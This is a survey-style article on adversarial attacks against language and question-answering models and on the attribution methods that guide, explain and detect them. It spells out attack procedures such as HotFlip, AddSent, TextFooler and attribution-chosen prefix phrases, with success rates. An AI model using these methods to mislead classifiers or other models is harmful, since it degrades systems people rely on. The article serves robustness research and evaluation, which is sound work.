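# Adversarial attacks on language models and the interpretation methods that guide, explain and detect them

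## Adversarial text, and the methods that explain a prediction

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong but a human reader would not. The alteration is called the perturbation, and the model under attack is called the victim model. By 2004, researchers had already described how spammers got past statistical mail filters by padding their messages with harmless words. Most of the present vocabulary comes from image recognition, where Christian Szegedy and others showed around 2014 that changes too small for a person to see could make a neural network misclassify an image.

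Interpretation methods estimate which words, or which internal parts of the network, a model's prediction on a single input depends on. They usually produce an attribution, which is a score for each input word that measures how much the word contributed. Developers use attributions to find out why a model went wrong, and an attacker can use the same scores to decide which word to change. Many attacks and many explanations also start from the gradient of the model's output with respect to its input.

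### What counts as an adversarial text

In the formulation of *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018), a survey, the attacker looks for the input x′ closest to the original x to which the model f gives a different label:

minimise ‖x − x′‖ subject to f(x) = l, f(x′) = l′, l ≠ l′

This is fairly easy for a photograph. Pixel values lie on a continuous scale, so the distance between two images has an obvious meaning, and the attacker can use the gradient to shift every pixel slightly in the direction that most increases the model's error. Words are discrete, so no word lies one per cent of the way from "good" to "dull", and researchers have no agreed measure of how far apart two sentences are. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) also points out that readers easily notice a flipped letter or a swapped word, and that grammar-checking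 software will catch many of these changes.

The formula leaves out meaning. As Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) point out in *HotFlip*, changing "good" to "bad" in "this was a good movie" should also change the sentiment label. A model that gives a new label there has made no mistake. The altered text is adversarial only if a reader would still give the original answer.

Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, turned this condition into a measurement for machine translation. They score the altered source sentence's similarity to the original from 0 to 1, then add the fraction of the translation's quality that the attack destroyed. A sum above 1 means that the attack harmed the output more than the input. Against one word-based French–English system, an attack that could substitute any word scores about 1.00 on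 their figures, meaning it damaged the translation about as much as the source sentence, while an attack that only swapped letters inside a word scores about 1.10. The similarity measure counts shared runs of characters, which probably favors letter-swapping, but Michel and colleagues preferred it because it agreed with human judges better than two common alternatives.

### Kinds of perturbation, kinds of access

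Surveys usually sort attacks by the unit of text they change, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* (Huq and Pervin, 2020) does. At the character level, an attacker inserts, deletes or swaps letters. In an example from Ebrahimi and colleagues, a classifier labels a news story about Soweto's centenary as world news with 57% confidence. Changing "mood" to "mooP" switches the label to science and technology, with 95% confidence.

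Word-level attacks typically replace words with near-synonyms. Huq and Pervin reproduce a film review from *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018) that a classifier rated negative with 78% confidence. The classifier rated the review positive, with 59.8% confidence, after the attack replaced "terrible" with "horrific", "kids" with "youngsters" and a couple of other words. Finding such substitutes takes some care, because a word with a similar numerical representation may not fit the grammar of the sentence.

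Attackers can insert new sentences into a text or paraphrase the existing ones. Huq and Pervin write that attackers had so far only inserted sentences, but *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (2018) had already combined paraphrases of sentences with paraphrases of words. An advantage of insertion is that it leaves the original text intact. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) took a paragraph about Super Bowl quarterbacks and added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." A model that had correctly answered "John Elway" when asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII switched to "Jeff Dean". The addition can be as short as a phrase. In *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) lowered a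 model's accuracy by putting "in not many words" in front of its questions.

An attacker with white-box access has the victim model's parameters and can compute its gradients. An attacker with black-box access sees only the model's outputs, and attacks differ in which outputs they need. One of Jia and Liang's attacks needs the model's probability for each possible answer, another needs only the answer itself, and a third adds a randomly chosen sentence that human workers have approved, without querying the model. An untargeted attack succeeds if it causes any error, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model produces the particular output the attacker wants. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack achieves its aim.

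### Oversensitivity and overstability

The misfiled Soweto story is a case of oversensitivity, in which a model changes its answer although the meaning of the text has not changed. Overstability is the opposite fault, in which the meaning changes but the model keeps its answer. Jia and Liang illustrate it with the sentence "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" and a near-copy in which Tadakatsu moves there in 1881. A model that relies on shared words treats the two as the same statement. The sentences Jia and Liang add exploit this fault, since the attacked model does not distinguish a sentence that answers the question from one that merely resembles it. Tests should cover both faults, because a model that gave the same reply to every input would show no oversensitivity.

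Oversensitivity has shrunk as models have improved. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), a study of how models choose under risk, found that larger and more sophisticated models gave responses that were much more stable to irrelevant variation. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) tested four models from 2024 and 2025 on graded changes to wording, format and input quality. When the changes preserved meaning, the two stronger models, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had stability scores of at least 0.96 and 0.91 respectively, while the small phi4-mini fell to 0.47 on degraded input. These scores are averages over planned variations, so even a high score doesn't rule out a single wording that an attacker could exploit.

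All four models failed on questions with an impossible premise, though they mostly declined, correctly, to answer when information was missing. This failure seems related to overstability, since the model answers a question that no longer makes sense.

### How attributions score a word

A language model first turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into an embedding, a list of numbers. Here x₁, …, xₙ are the embeddings of the tokens in a sentence, and f(x) is the model's score for a given label.

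Leave-one-out is the plainest attribution. Delete a word, run the model again and record how far the score falls:

score(i) = f(x) − f(x without word i)

Bastings and Filippova (2020) explain in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, their comparison of the main methods, that some researchers set the word's embedding to zero and others remove the word from the sentence. Either way, a sentence of n words requires n + 1 runs of the model. A black-box attacker can use the method because it needs only the model's confidence. However, the altered sentence may be unlike anything in the training data, and the confidence may fall for that reason rather than because the word mattered.

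Other methods use the gradient gᵢ, a list of slopes that records how f responds to a tiny change in each number of the embedding xᵢ. Its length as a vector, ‖gᵢ‖, is the gradient norm. *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (2015) was an early application to language. It approximated the network near one input with a linear function and used the size of each derivative to measure how sensitive the decision was. Another method, gradient times embedding, takes the dot product gᵢ·xᵢ. Bastings and Filippova distinguish the norm, which measures sensitivity (how much a change in the input would change the output), from the product, which measures saliency (the effect of the actual word on the prediction).

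Both can fail when a model is confident, because its output curve has gone flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example, a function that climbs steadily from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 from there on. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so a gradient method gives x no credit, although raising x from 0 to 2 produced the entire output. Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from an uninformative input x′, the baseline, to the real input x. For a model output F,

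IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here i picks out a single number in the input, and a word's score is the sum of the scores for the numbers in its embedding. In the example the slope is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second, so the integral is ½ and the score is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the whole change in the output. In general, the scores sum to F(x) − F(x′), a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. In practice a computer approximates the integral with a sum over points along the line, and they found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the sum within 5% of the integral.

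Whoever applies the method has to choose a baseline. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend embeddings of all zeros, which correspond to no real word. They argue that training tends to leave unimportant words with small embeddings. Mudrakarta and colleagues, whose models answer questions about pictures, tables and passages, use an empty question as the baseline and keep the picture, table or passage unchanged, so that the scores apply only to the question.

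Leave-one-out credits don't have to add up to the change in output. For example, a function that returns the smaller of two numbers gives 1 for the input (1, 3) and 0 for the baseline (0, 0). Setting either number to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0, so leave-one-out credits each number with 1, for a total of 2, twice the actual change. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first number. A third method, which averages over the orders in which the numbers could be changed from baseline to input, gives each a half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one of these last two answers is "somewhat subjective". They prove that integrated gradients is the only method in its family that treats interchangeable inputs alike, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cautions that such proofs fix the class of attributions and the path in advance.

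Many models compute attention weights as part of making a prediction, so obtaining them takes no extra computation. At an attention step, the network assigns each position a weight that sets how much of that position's content passes on. Bastings and Filippova advise against using these weights as importance scores when the aim is to find the words that drove a prediction. The weights describe one point in the computation, and by then the content at a word's position may already include information from its neighbours. Bastings and Filippova also cite experiments by Jain and Wallace, who could often find a completely different set of weights that led to the same prediction.

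Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model computes, while plausibility is how sensible it looks to a person. A faithful explanation of a bad model may look absurd. Faithfulness is hard to test. Sundararajan and colleagues could not devise an experiment that separated a faulty attribution from a faulty model, so they turned to axioms. Their axioms rule out certain errors, but the function above shows that two methods can produce attributions with the same correct total and still divide it differently among the inputs. Attributions can also be unstable, shifting under small changes to the input that don't affect the prediction.

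### The mathematics that attack and explanation share

Let L be the loss, a number that is high when the model is wrong, so that training lowers it and an attacker tries to raise it. Let e be the embedding of one word and g the gradient of L at e. To first order, which means treating the loss as a straight slope around e, replacing e with another embedding e′ changes the loss by

(e′ − e)·g

and setting the embedding to zero changes it by −e·g.

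Attackers use the first expression. Michel and colleagues evaluate it for every position in the sentence and every word in the vocabulary, then take the largest value. This requires one gradient computation and a matrix multiplication instead of thousands of separate runs of the model. HotFlip uses the same estimate. The second expression approximates leave-one-out and, apart from its sign, is gradient times embedding.

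An invented example with two-number embeddings shows how far the two can diverge. Let g = (0.4, −0.2), e = (1, 2) and e′ = (3, 1). Then

e·g = 0.4 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0

(e′ − e)·g = 0.4 × 2 + (−0.2) × (−1) = 1.0

Gradient times embedding gives the word a score of zero, so an attacker who ranked words by that score would pass over it, even though the swap should raise the loss by 1.0. The score measures the word's contribution compared with having no word there, whereas its usefulness to an attacker depends on which other words in the vocabulary could replace it. The gradient norm, √(0.16 + 0.04) or about 0.45, would have flagged the word.

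The reason is an inequality that *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) applies to whole prompts. To first order, a change in the input can alter the output by no more than the gradient norm times the size of the change. In the example, both changes have size √5 (about 2.24), so the limit is 1.0 for each. The swap moves the embedding exactly along the gradient, so it reaches the limit. Setting the embedding to zero moves it at right angles to the gradient, so it has no effect. A large gradient norm therefore marks a word that could do damage if a suitable replacement exists and the attacker finds it.

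Liu and Chu use the limit to explain oversensitivity in small open models, none larger than 4 billion parameters. They expected a network to bring the internal states of two prompts with the same meaning closer together as it processed them. In Llama 3.2 3B, however, the distance between the two states grew from near 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the last ones, and the limit on how far the outputs could differ grew with it. A high limit allows the outputs to differ greatly but doesn't mean that they will. When Liu and Chu made the two states identical at a chosen layer, the sensitivity fell, but this was almost certain to happen because they had erased the difference between the states.

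The straight-slope estimate is most reliable for small steps, but the step from one word to another is often long. Michel and colleagues tried restricting replacements to a word's ten nearest neighbours, partly to keep the estimate accurate. Integrated gradients can give the exact change instead. If the original sentence is the baseline and the altered one is the input, completeness means that the attributions sum to the full change the swap produces. But this requires computing many gradients for each candidate word, which the estimate was meant to avoid.

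### AllenNLP Interpret

In 2019 researchers at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of California, Irvine, presented *AllenNLP Interpret*, an open-source toolkit that uses gradients to produce both saliency maps, which shade each word by its attribution, and adversarial attacks (Wallace, Tuyls and colleagues, 2019). They class both as interpretations of a model. The toolkit's core routine returns the gradient of the loss with respect to the word embeddings for any model in the AllenNLP library. The loss uses the model's own prediction as the label, because the aim is to explain that prediction, whether or not it was correct.

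Three saliency methods use that routine: the plain gradient, integrated gradients, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many slightly noisy copies of the input. Two attacks also use it: a word-level HotFlip and input reduction, which removes words for as long as the prediction stays the same. The toolkit covered six tasks, including reading comprehension, sentiment classification and filling in hidden words. For every saliency method, it reduces each word's list of numbers to a single norm. The norm is simple to display but has no sign, so integrated gradients in this form no longer sum to the change in the output.

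One of the demonstrations hides the second word of a sentence about someone rushing to the emergency room "to see her patient". BERT, a language model from Google, gives "nurse" a probability of 47.1% and "doctor" 10.0%, and the saliency map highlights "her" and "emergency". In another, HotFlip replaces "anyone" with "inadequate" in a favourable review that ends "I would recommend it to anyone!", which changes the classifier's prediction from positive to negative. The new sentence is ungrammatical and the new word is disparaging, so a human reader might be unsure whether the review is still positive. Wallace and colleagues present the example as showing how the model's prediction would change if someone replaced certain words.

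## Question answering: attributions used to write adversarial questions

HotFlip calculates which replacement words to use, such as "inadequate" in a favourable review, whereas Mudrakarta and colleagues wrote their adversarial questions by hand. They scored the words of each question with integrated gradients, then looked for scores that a human reader would find odd, such as a high score for "how" or a score near zero for the noun the question was about. They wrote new questions to exploit these oddities. The models were already trained, and the researchers did not change their parameters.

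The method relies on people's ability to judge which words in a question should matter. Most people can see that "symmetrical" ought to matter in "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building?", so an attribution score near zero for that word is a reason to test the model further. This check is feasible, whereas nobody can read hundreds of thousands of training examples to see whether they resemble the questions real users ask.

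### Questions about images

The brick question comes from VQA 1.0, a dataset of about 614,000 questions on 205,000 photographs. The model that Mudrakarta and colleagues studied picks one of the 3,000 most frequent answers in its training data. It answered 61.1% of the validation questions correctly, compared with 66.7% for the best system of the time. It answered the brick question correctly ("very"), but only a few words, among them "how" and "bricks", had high attribution scores. When low-scoring words were replaced, the model still answered "very", both to "how spherical are the white bricks on either side of the building" and to "how fast are the bricks speaking on either side of the building".

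To measure this overstability across the whole dataset, Mudrakarta and colleagues listed the words that most often had the highest score in a question. They then deleted all other words from every question and recorded the model's accuracy as the list grew. With "color" as the only word left, the model kept more than half of its original accuracy. However, it kept 44.3% of that accuracy with no words at all, answering about 27% of the questions correctly from the picture alone. Most of the accuracy kept with "color" therefore comes from the picture and the answers the model favours by default, and the word itself adds a little. The next words on the list were "many", "what", "is", "there" and "how". They suspect that the model uses such words to determine the type of answer (a colour, a number, yes or no) and then selects from the few answers of that type that it can give for the picture.

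Another test replaced the subject of each question with a noun that consistently had a low score, such as "childhood", "copyrights" or "tweet". Averaged over ten such nouns, the model gave the same answer to 75.6% of the questions it had originally answered correctly. A question about the colour of childhood has no correct answer, so the test only measures whether the answer changes. Given the 44.3%, many of these answers would probably have stayed the same with no question at all. Mudrakarta and colleagues chose the nouns because the model ignored them, so an ordinary noun might have changed more answers.

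### Attack phrases and control phrases

Mudrakarta and colleagues also used the model's reliance on generic words to attack it. They built short phrases from generic words with high attribution scores and put them in front of the questions, which should not change the answers. "In not a lot of words" reduced accuracy from 61.1% to 35.5%, "in not many words" to 32.5%, and "what is the answer to" to 31.7%. If an attacker can use whichever of the three phrases works on a given question, accuracy falls to 19%, below the model's accuracy with an empty question.

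Three phrases made of words with low scores, "tell me", "answer this" and "answer this for me", together reduced accuracy only to 46.9%.

The controls connect the damage to the attributions. Putting any phrase in front of a question makes it longer and less like the training questions, so some loss is expected whatever the phrase says. The control phrases lowered accuracy by 14.2 points, and the attack phrases lowered it by 42.1. The most likely explanation for the other 27.9 points is the property Mudrakarta and colleagues used to choose the words. Without the controls, the fall to 19% would still show that the model is fragile, but any odd phrase might have caused it.

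San Joaquin and Skubacz (2022), in *Applying Multilingual Models to Question Answering (QA)*, attacked a classifier that predicts whether a passage contains the answer to a question. They applied integrated gradients to five examples of each class and found that full stops and commas pushed the classifier towards "answerable". When they replaced these with question marks and dashes, its confidence in the correct label fell for many examples. They present this as evidence that attributions can guide an attack. But they report no results for swapping other characters, and replacing every full stop with a question mark might lower a classifier's confidence whatever the attributions showed.

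The controls used by Mudrakarta and colleagues also have weaknesses. The control phrases have two to four words, while the attack phrases have four to six. In the fairest single comparison, between two four-word phrases, the attack "in not many words" lowered accuracy to 32.5% and the control "answer this for me" lowered it to 49.8%. That gap of 17 points is still large. An attacker also may not need integrated gradients to find such words. "Many" usually appears in questions that ask for a number, so an attacker could have guessed that it would mislead the model. The experiment shows that high-scoring words make better attack phrases than low-scoring ones, but Mudrakarta and colleagues did not compare them with words picked by intuition.

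A phrase used as a control for one model may also work as an attack on another. Halbe (2020), in *Exploring Weaknesses of VQA Models through Attribution Driven Insights*, repeated the prefix attacks on VizWiz, a dataset of photographs that blind people took and asked questions about. He computed the attributions on one model and tried the phrases on two others. One was Pythia, which had won the 2018 VizWiz challenge. The other had the same design as the model in the original experiment, but he trained it from scratch on VizWiz.

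| Phrase in front of the question | Original model, VQA 1.0 | Same design, VizWiz | Pythia, VizWiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 61.1% | 48.8% | 53% |
| "in not many words" | 32.5% | 44.5% | 42.3% |
| "what is the answer to" | 31.7% | 44.7% | 43.5% |
| "answer this for me" | 49.8% | 45.9% | 46.3% |

In all three models "answer this for me" lowers accuracy the least, but on VizWiz its advantage shrinks to a few points, and to just over one point in the model with the same design. The VizWiz models could lose less accuracy because they still scored 38.4% and 35.4% with an empty question. In Halbe's attributions "this" was a high-scoring word, so the phrase no longer qualified as a control. Attribution scores depend on the training data as well as the design, so anyone who repeats the experiment has to choose new controls for each model.

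Halbe also replaced words in the questions with low-scoring words that changed the meaning. The models mostly answered "unanswerable", and he concludes that they don't rely too much on the picture. This conclusion may be too generous, because Pythia already answered "unanswerable" to 58% of the unaltered questions. It may have given its most common answer by default, rather than because the question had stopped making sense.

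### Questions about tables

Neural Programmer, the second model in the original study, answers questions about tables from Wikipedia. It turns each question into a four-step program, with steps such as picking the first row or finding the largest value in a column, and runs the program on the table. Its errors are easier to diagnose than the image model's because integrated gradients can explain each step separately.

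For the question "which nation earned the most gold medals?", the word "gold" caused the model to choose the operation "first", which picks the first row. The answer was correct only because the table listed the nations in order of rank. On a version of the dataset with tables altered to test for this kind of dependence on row order, accuracy fell from 33.5% to 23%. The model also chose some operations without regard to the question, and about 36.9% of them were the same when the question was empty. Column names such as "rank", "gold" and "silver" made it leave out the last row, presumably because many medal tables end with a row of totals. In a medal table without totals, the model would leave out a real entry.

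Some small words also had strong effects. In "what ethnicity is at the top?", the word "at" triggered the operation "next", and deleting it led to a wrong answer. Mudrakarta and colleagues deleted such words from all the questions the model had answered correctly, which reduced accuracy to 28.5%. Accuracy could not have risen, since they did not change the other questions. Still, people often leave these words out when they type queries into a search box.

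The attack phrases worked even better here than on images. The phrase "in not a lot of words" contains "not", which triggers three different operations. It reduced accuracy to 20.6% when added at the start of the question and to 10.0% at the end. Accuracy was 3.3% with the four attack phrases together and 27.1% with the control phrases, "please answer" and "do you know".

These totals are not quite comparable, because four phrases give an attacker more chances than two. But Mudrakarta and colleagues also report that two of the attack phrases, "in not a lot of words" and "if its all the same", reduced accuracy to 5.6%, which is still more than 21 points lower than with the two control phrases. Every attack phrase also reduced accuracy more than either control, wherever it appeared in the question.

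### AddSent

For questions about a passage of text, a way of writing adversarial examples already existed. The attack that made a model name Jeff Dean as a Super Bowl quarterback is called AddSent. Jia and Liang designed it to produce a sentence that resembles an answer to the question but leaves the true answer unchanged. It has four steps:

1. Change the question. AddSent replaces nouns and adjectives with their opposites, and names and numbers with similar ones. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
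2. Pick a false answer of the same type as the true one from a fixed list, here "Central Park".
3. Combine the two into a statement, using about 50 hand-written rules: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Have five crowdworkers correct the sentence, and three others reject versions that are ungrammatical or that really do answer the question.

The attack then tries each approved version at the end of the passage and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. Across sixteen published models, the average F1 score (a measure of word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one) fell from 75.4 to 36.4. The four models that Jia and Liang studied in detail took 96.6% of their wrong answers from the added sentence.

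Human readers did much better. Their score fell from 92.6 to 89.2 when the passage contained one approved sentence chosen at random. It fell to 79.5 on the full attack, but that score counts only the worst of up to five attempts, so ordinary mistakes also lower it.

AddSent always changes the question in the same way, whichever words the model relies on. Mudrakarta and colleagues thought this could explain why it sometimes fails. In the question "Where according to gross state product does Victoria rank in Australia?", the word "Australia" had a high attribution score for the model they studied. AddSent had changed it to "New Zealand", and the added sentence did not fool the model. The sentence did fool the model when they put "Australia" back.

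They checked the idea on 1,000 attacks against questions that the model had answered correctly. 508 of the attacks succeeded and 492 failed. When the added sentence lacked a high-scoring noun or adjective, 63% of the attacks failed, compared with 40% in all other cases. These percentages imply groups of about 400 and 600 attacks, respectively.

Because the scores came from the original passage, the result shows that attributions hold some information about attacks that have not yet been tried on the model. It doesn't show that the high score causes the difference. A sentence that lacks an important word has often lost other words too, and it may fail because it no longer looks much like the question. Jia and Liang had found a similar pattern without using attributions. For one model, 32.7% of the questions it still answered correctly under attack had eight words or fewer, compared with 11.8%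 of those it got wrong. Their explanation is that changing one word of a short question leaves little in common between the question and the added sentence. Separating the two explanations would require comparing sentences that differ from the question by the same number of words, some lacking a high-scoring word and others a low-scoring one.

Restoring the important word, as with "Australia", is closer to an experiment. Mudrakarta and colleagues show five failed attacks they repaired this way. But in three of the five, including the one about Australia, they also moved the sentence from the end of the passage to the beginning, so it's unclear which change made those attacks work.

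### Predicting which questions will resist

A rule based on this split, predicting failure whenever a high-scoring word was missing and success otherwise, would be right in about 61% of the 1,000 cases, compared with 51% for always predicting success. Ye, Nair and Durrett (2021) tested this kind of forecast directly in *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals*. They asked whether the explanation of a model's answer to one question could be used to predict its behaviour on altered versions of the same example, without running the model on them.

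The experiment used RoBERTa, a newer language model that scored 92.2 on the ordinary questions and 68.0 on the adversarial ones. It covered 276 AddSent questions that each had more than three valid attacks. A question counted as resistant if the model's answer survived all of its attacks, and was predicted to be resistant if the total attribution of its proper nouns and numbers exceeded a threshold. These are the words AddSent changes, so a model that gives them weight should be able to distinguish the added sentence from one that answers the question.

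| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always guess the commoner outcome | 52.1% |
| The model's confidence in its original answer | 58.3% |
| Integrated gradients | 61.6% |
| LIME | 67.7% |
| Layer-wise attention attribution | 70.0% |

LIME fits a simple linear model to the victim's outputs on many altered copies of the input and uses that model's weights as scores. Ye and colleagues' layer-wise attention attribution applies the idea behind integrated gradients to the attention weights. It scales the weights of one layer at a time from zero up to their real values and adds up the gradients along the way. This gives a score to each pair of words, such as a word in the question and a word in the passage, so the score can reflect a comparison between the two.

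The best method beats the model's own confidence by almost 12 points, but it gets about three in ten questions wrong. Ye and colleagues also set each threshold to the value that gave the highest accuracy on these same 276 questions, which inflates the accuracy of every method in the table that uses one. They also report the chance that a randomly chosen resistant question scores higher than a randomly chosen vulnerable one, which doesn't depend on a threshold. It is 72.1% for their method, 61.1% for integrated gradients and 57.8% for confidence, where guessing would give 50%. Their method therefore keeps its advantage over confidence without a threshold, but integrated gradients, the method that Mudrakarta and colleagues used, is only slightly better than confidence.

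One reason may be that a score for a single word shows that the word mattered but not how the model used it. Ye and colleagues give the example of a question about two films, which RoBERTa correctly answers with "yes". Integrated gradients highlights the word "documentary" in the description of each film, but the model still answered "yes" after Ye and colleagues changed either word, or both, to "romance". It was apparently not comparing the two words, although a reader would naturally conclude from the highlighting that it was. On 50 yes-or-no questions of this sort, layer-wise attention attribution correctly predicted in 84% of cases whether such changes would alter the answer, compared with 72% for the best single-word methods. None of the methods could account for the model often changing its answer when the paragraphs came in a different order.

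### Newer models

Retraining on AddSent examples appears to solve the problem. *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh, 2026) reports that ELECTRA-base, a 110-million-parameter model, answered 85.5% of ordinary questions and 68.9% of AddSent questions exactly right. After training on a mixture with 20% AddSent examples, the model answered 90.0% of ordinary questions and 88.4% of AddSent questions exactly right.

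Jia and Liang had already found that this kind of improvement can shrink sharply when the attack changes. Retraining raised their model's score on AddSent from 34.8 to 70.4. They then used different false answers and put the added sentence at the beginning of the passage instead of the end. On this version, the retrained model scored 39.2 and the original scored 34.3. The retrained model had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the false answers it saw in training, such as "Jeff Dean". The AddSent figures for ELECTRA-base don't rule out the same shortcut, because the training and test examples came from the same attack.

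Distracting sentences also mislead much larger models. *EXCISE* (Hong, Son and colleagues, 2026) adds one irrelevant sentence to questions from medical licensing exams. In one example, the added sentence says that the patient's aunt has a parrot with teardrop-shaped feathers, and Llama-3.1-8B changes its answer from "smudge cells" to "teardrop cells". When Llama reasoned step by step, it labelled the parrot a red herring but still used it as a clue. Accuracy fell by 19 to 32 percentage points across nine open models of 8 to 27 billion parameters, some of them trained for medicine or for reasoning. The test is severe because Hong and colleagues kept the sentence that most misled another model, much as AddSent keeps the most harmful version. An earlier set of medical distractors lowered the same nine models' accuracy by 7 to 13 points.

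Hong and colleagues use attribution to find the distracting sentence. They block the model's attention to one sentence at a time and record how much the chosen answer's lead over the runner-up shrinks. The most influential sentence may well be the key symptom rather than a distraction, so they keep it blocked only if the model's internal representation of it also fits badly with the rest of the case. This recovered 16.7 to 22.8 points in the three models they tried, but lost about 2 points on questions without a distractor.

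*The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) studies the same problem with a stricter control than Mudrakarta and colleagues used. It compares irrelevant context with neutral filler of exactly the same number of tokens, and still finds that the irrelevant context raises the attribution of the wrong answer. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) found that a false statement such as "Japan is in Africa" distracted language models more than a true one such as "Japan is in Asia". This may make AddSent more effective, since its sentences are usually false.

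Recent tests have found both faults in models that handle images. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025) reports that even GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash frequently changed their answers after a harmless rephrasing of the question or a shift of a few pixels in the picture. The test did not need attributions to find this oversensitivity.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) is closer to the subject-replacement test. It studies two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions, and estimates how much each layer contributes when a change to the instruction alters the output. Replacing the object in the instruction with a random one had almost the same effect as replacing it with a synonym. This suggests that the object named in the instruction has little influence on the models, although these layer effects don't measure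 how often the robot picks up the wrong object.

Generic tokens still get high attribution scores in current language models. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) found the largest attributions on spaces, punctuation that separates parts of the text, and the statement of the question. In one example from Gemma-4-E4B-it, intervening at a single high-scoring filler token shifted the model's output probabilities. A small change at a token without meaning may therefore have a large effect, as with "in not many words" in the image model, so a high score on such a token is not necessarily an attribution error.

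## Text classification: ranking words by importance before replacing them

Mudrakarta and colleagues worked by hand, but an attacker can automate the whole process against text classifiers, which assign a text to one of a few categories. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) presents TextFooler, an automated black-box attack that uses the classifier's confidence in each label. TextFooler scores every word by its importance to the classifier's decision, then replaces the most important words with synonyms until the decision changes.

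### How TextFooler works

The attack has five steps:

1. Delete each word in turn and score it by how much the classifier's confidence changes.
2. Sort the words by score and drop function words such as "the" and "when", because replacing them would break the grammar.
3. For the highest-scoring word, collect up to 50 near neighbours from a set of word embeddings designed to place synonyms close together.
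4. Discard candidates that are a different part of speech, and candidates that change the sentence too much. The Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns a whole sentence into a list of numbers, measures the change.
5. If any remaining candidate changes the label, pick the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original, and stop. If none does, pick the candidate that lowers the confidence most and go on to the next word.

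The score has two cases. Let F_Y(X) be the classifier's confidence in the original label Y for the text X, and let X∖w be the text without the word w. If the classifier still predicts Y after the deletion, the score is plain leave-one-out, F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w). If the deletion changes the predicted label to Z, the score also includes the confidence that Z gained:

score(w) = [F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)] + [F_Z(X∖w) − F_Z(X)]

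In an invented example, a classifier labels the review "The film was awful" negative, with confidence 0.95 for negative and 0.05 for positive. Deleting "film" leaves the label negative at 0.94, so "film" scores 0.01. Deleting "awful" changes the label, with negative at 0.30 and positive at 0.70. Its score is the fall in negative confidence plus the rise in positive confidence, (0.95 − 0.30) + (0.70 − 0.05) = 1.30, so the attack starts with "awful". If "terrible" leaves the label negative while "atrocious" and "frightful" both make it positive, TextFooler picks whichever of the last two keeps the sentence more similar to the original, even if the other would lower the negative confidence further.

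With only two labels, the extra term can't change the order of the words. A deletion that changes the label must push the original label's probability below 0.5, so it already causes a larger drop than any deletion that doesn't. With more labels, the term can change the order. Suppose a news classifier gives "sports" a probability of 0.90. Deleting one word lowers this to 0.35, but "sports" remains the most likely label because the rest is spread evenly over the other labels. Deleting another word lowers "sports" only to 0.45 but raises "business" from 0.05 to 0.50. The drops alone, 0.55 and 0.45, would rank the first word higher. With the extra term, the second word scores 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90 and ranks above the first.

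The sentence check in step 4 may be weaker than it sounds. The published pseudocode, unlike the accompanying description, compares each candidate with the text as altered so far, so several small changes could add up to a large one.

### Results on BERT

Jin and colleagues trained BERT models for each task, then attacked them on about 1,000 test texts per dataset. The last row is SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

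| Dataset | Average length in words | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR (one-sentence film reviews) | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| IMDB (full film reviews) | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| AG's News (news topics) | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Fake News (real or fake articles) | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |
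| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 8 | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 60 |

The accuracy after the attack counts as errors the texts the model already got wrong. On MR, the fall from 86.0% to 11.5% means the attack succeeded on about 87% of the texts BERT had classified correctly. It typically changed about three words in a 20-word sentence. Fake News was the hardest dataset to attack because making the model classify fake articles as real was much harder than making it classify real articles as fake, which the attack did easily.

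Two older networks, one convolutional and the other a recurrent network called an LSTM, did worse than BERT on every classification dataset. The LSTM's accuracy on IMDB fell from 89.8% to 0.3%. For example, TextFooler fooled the LSTM on the sentence "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality" by changing "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully".

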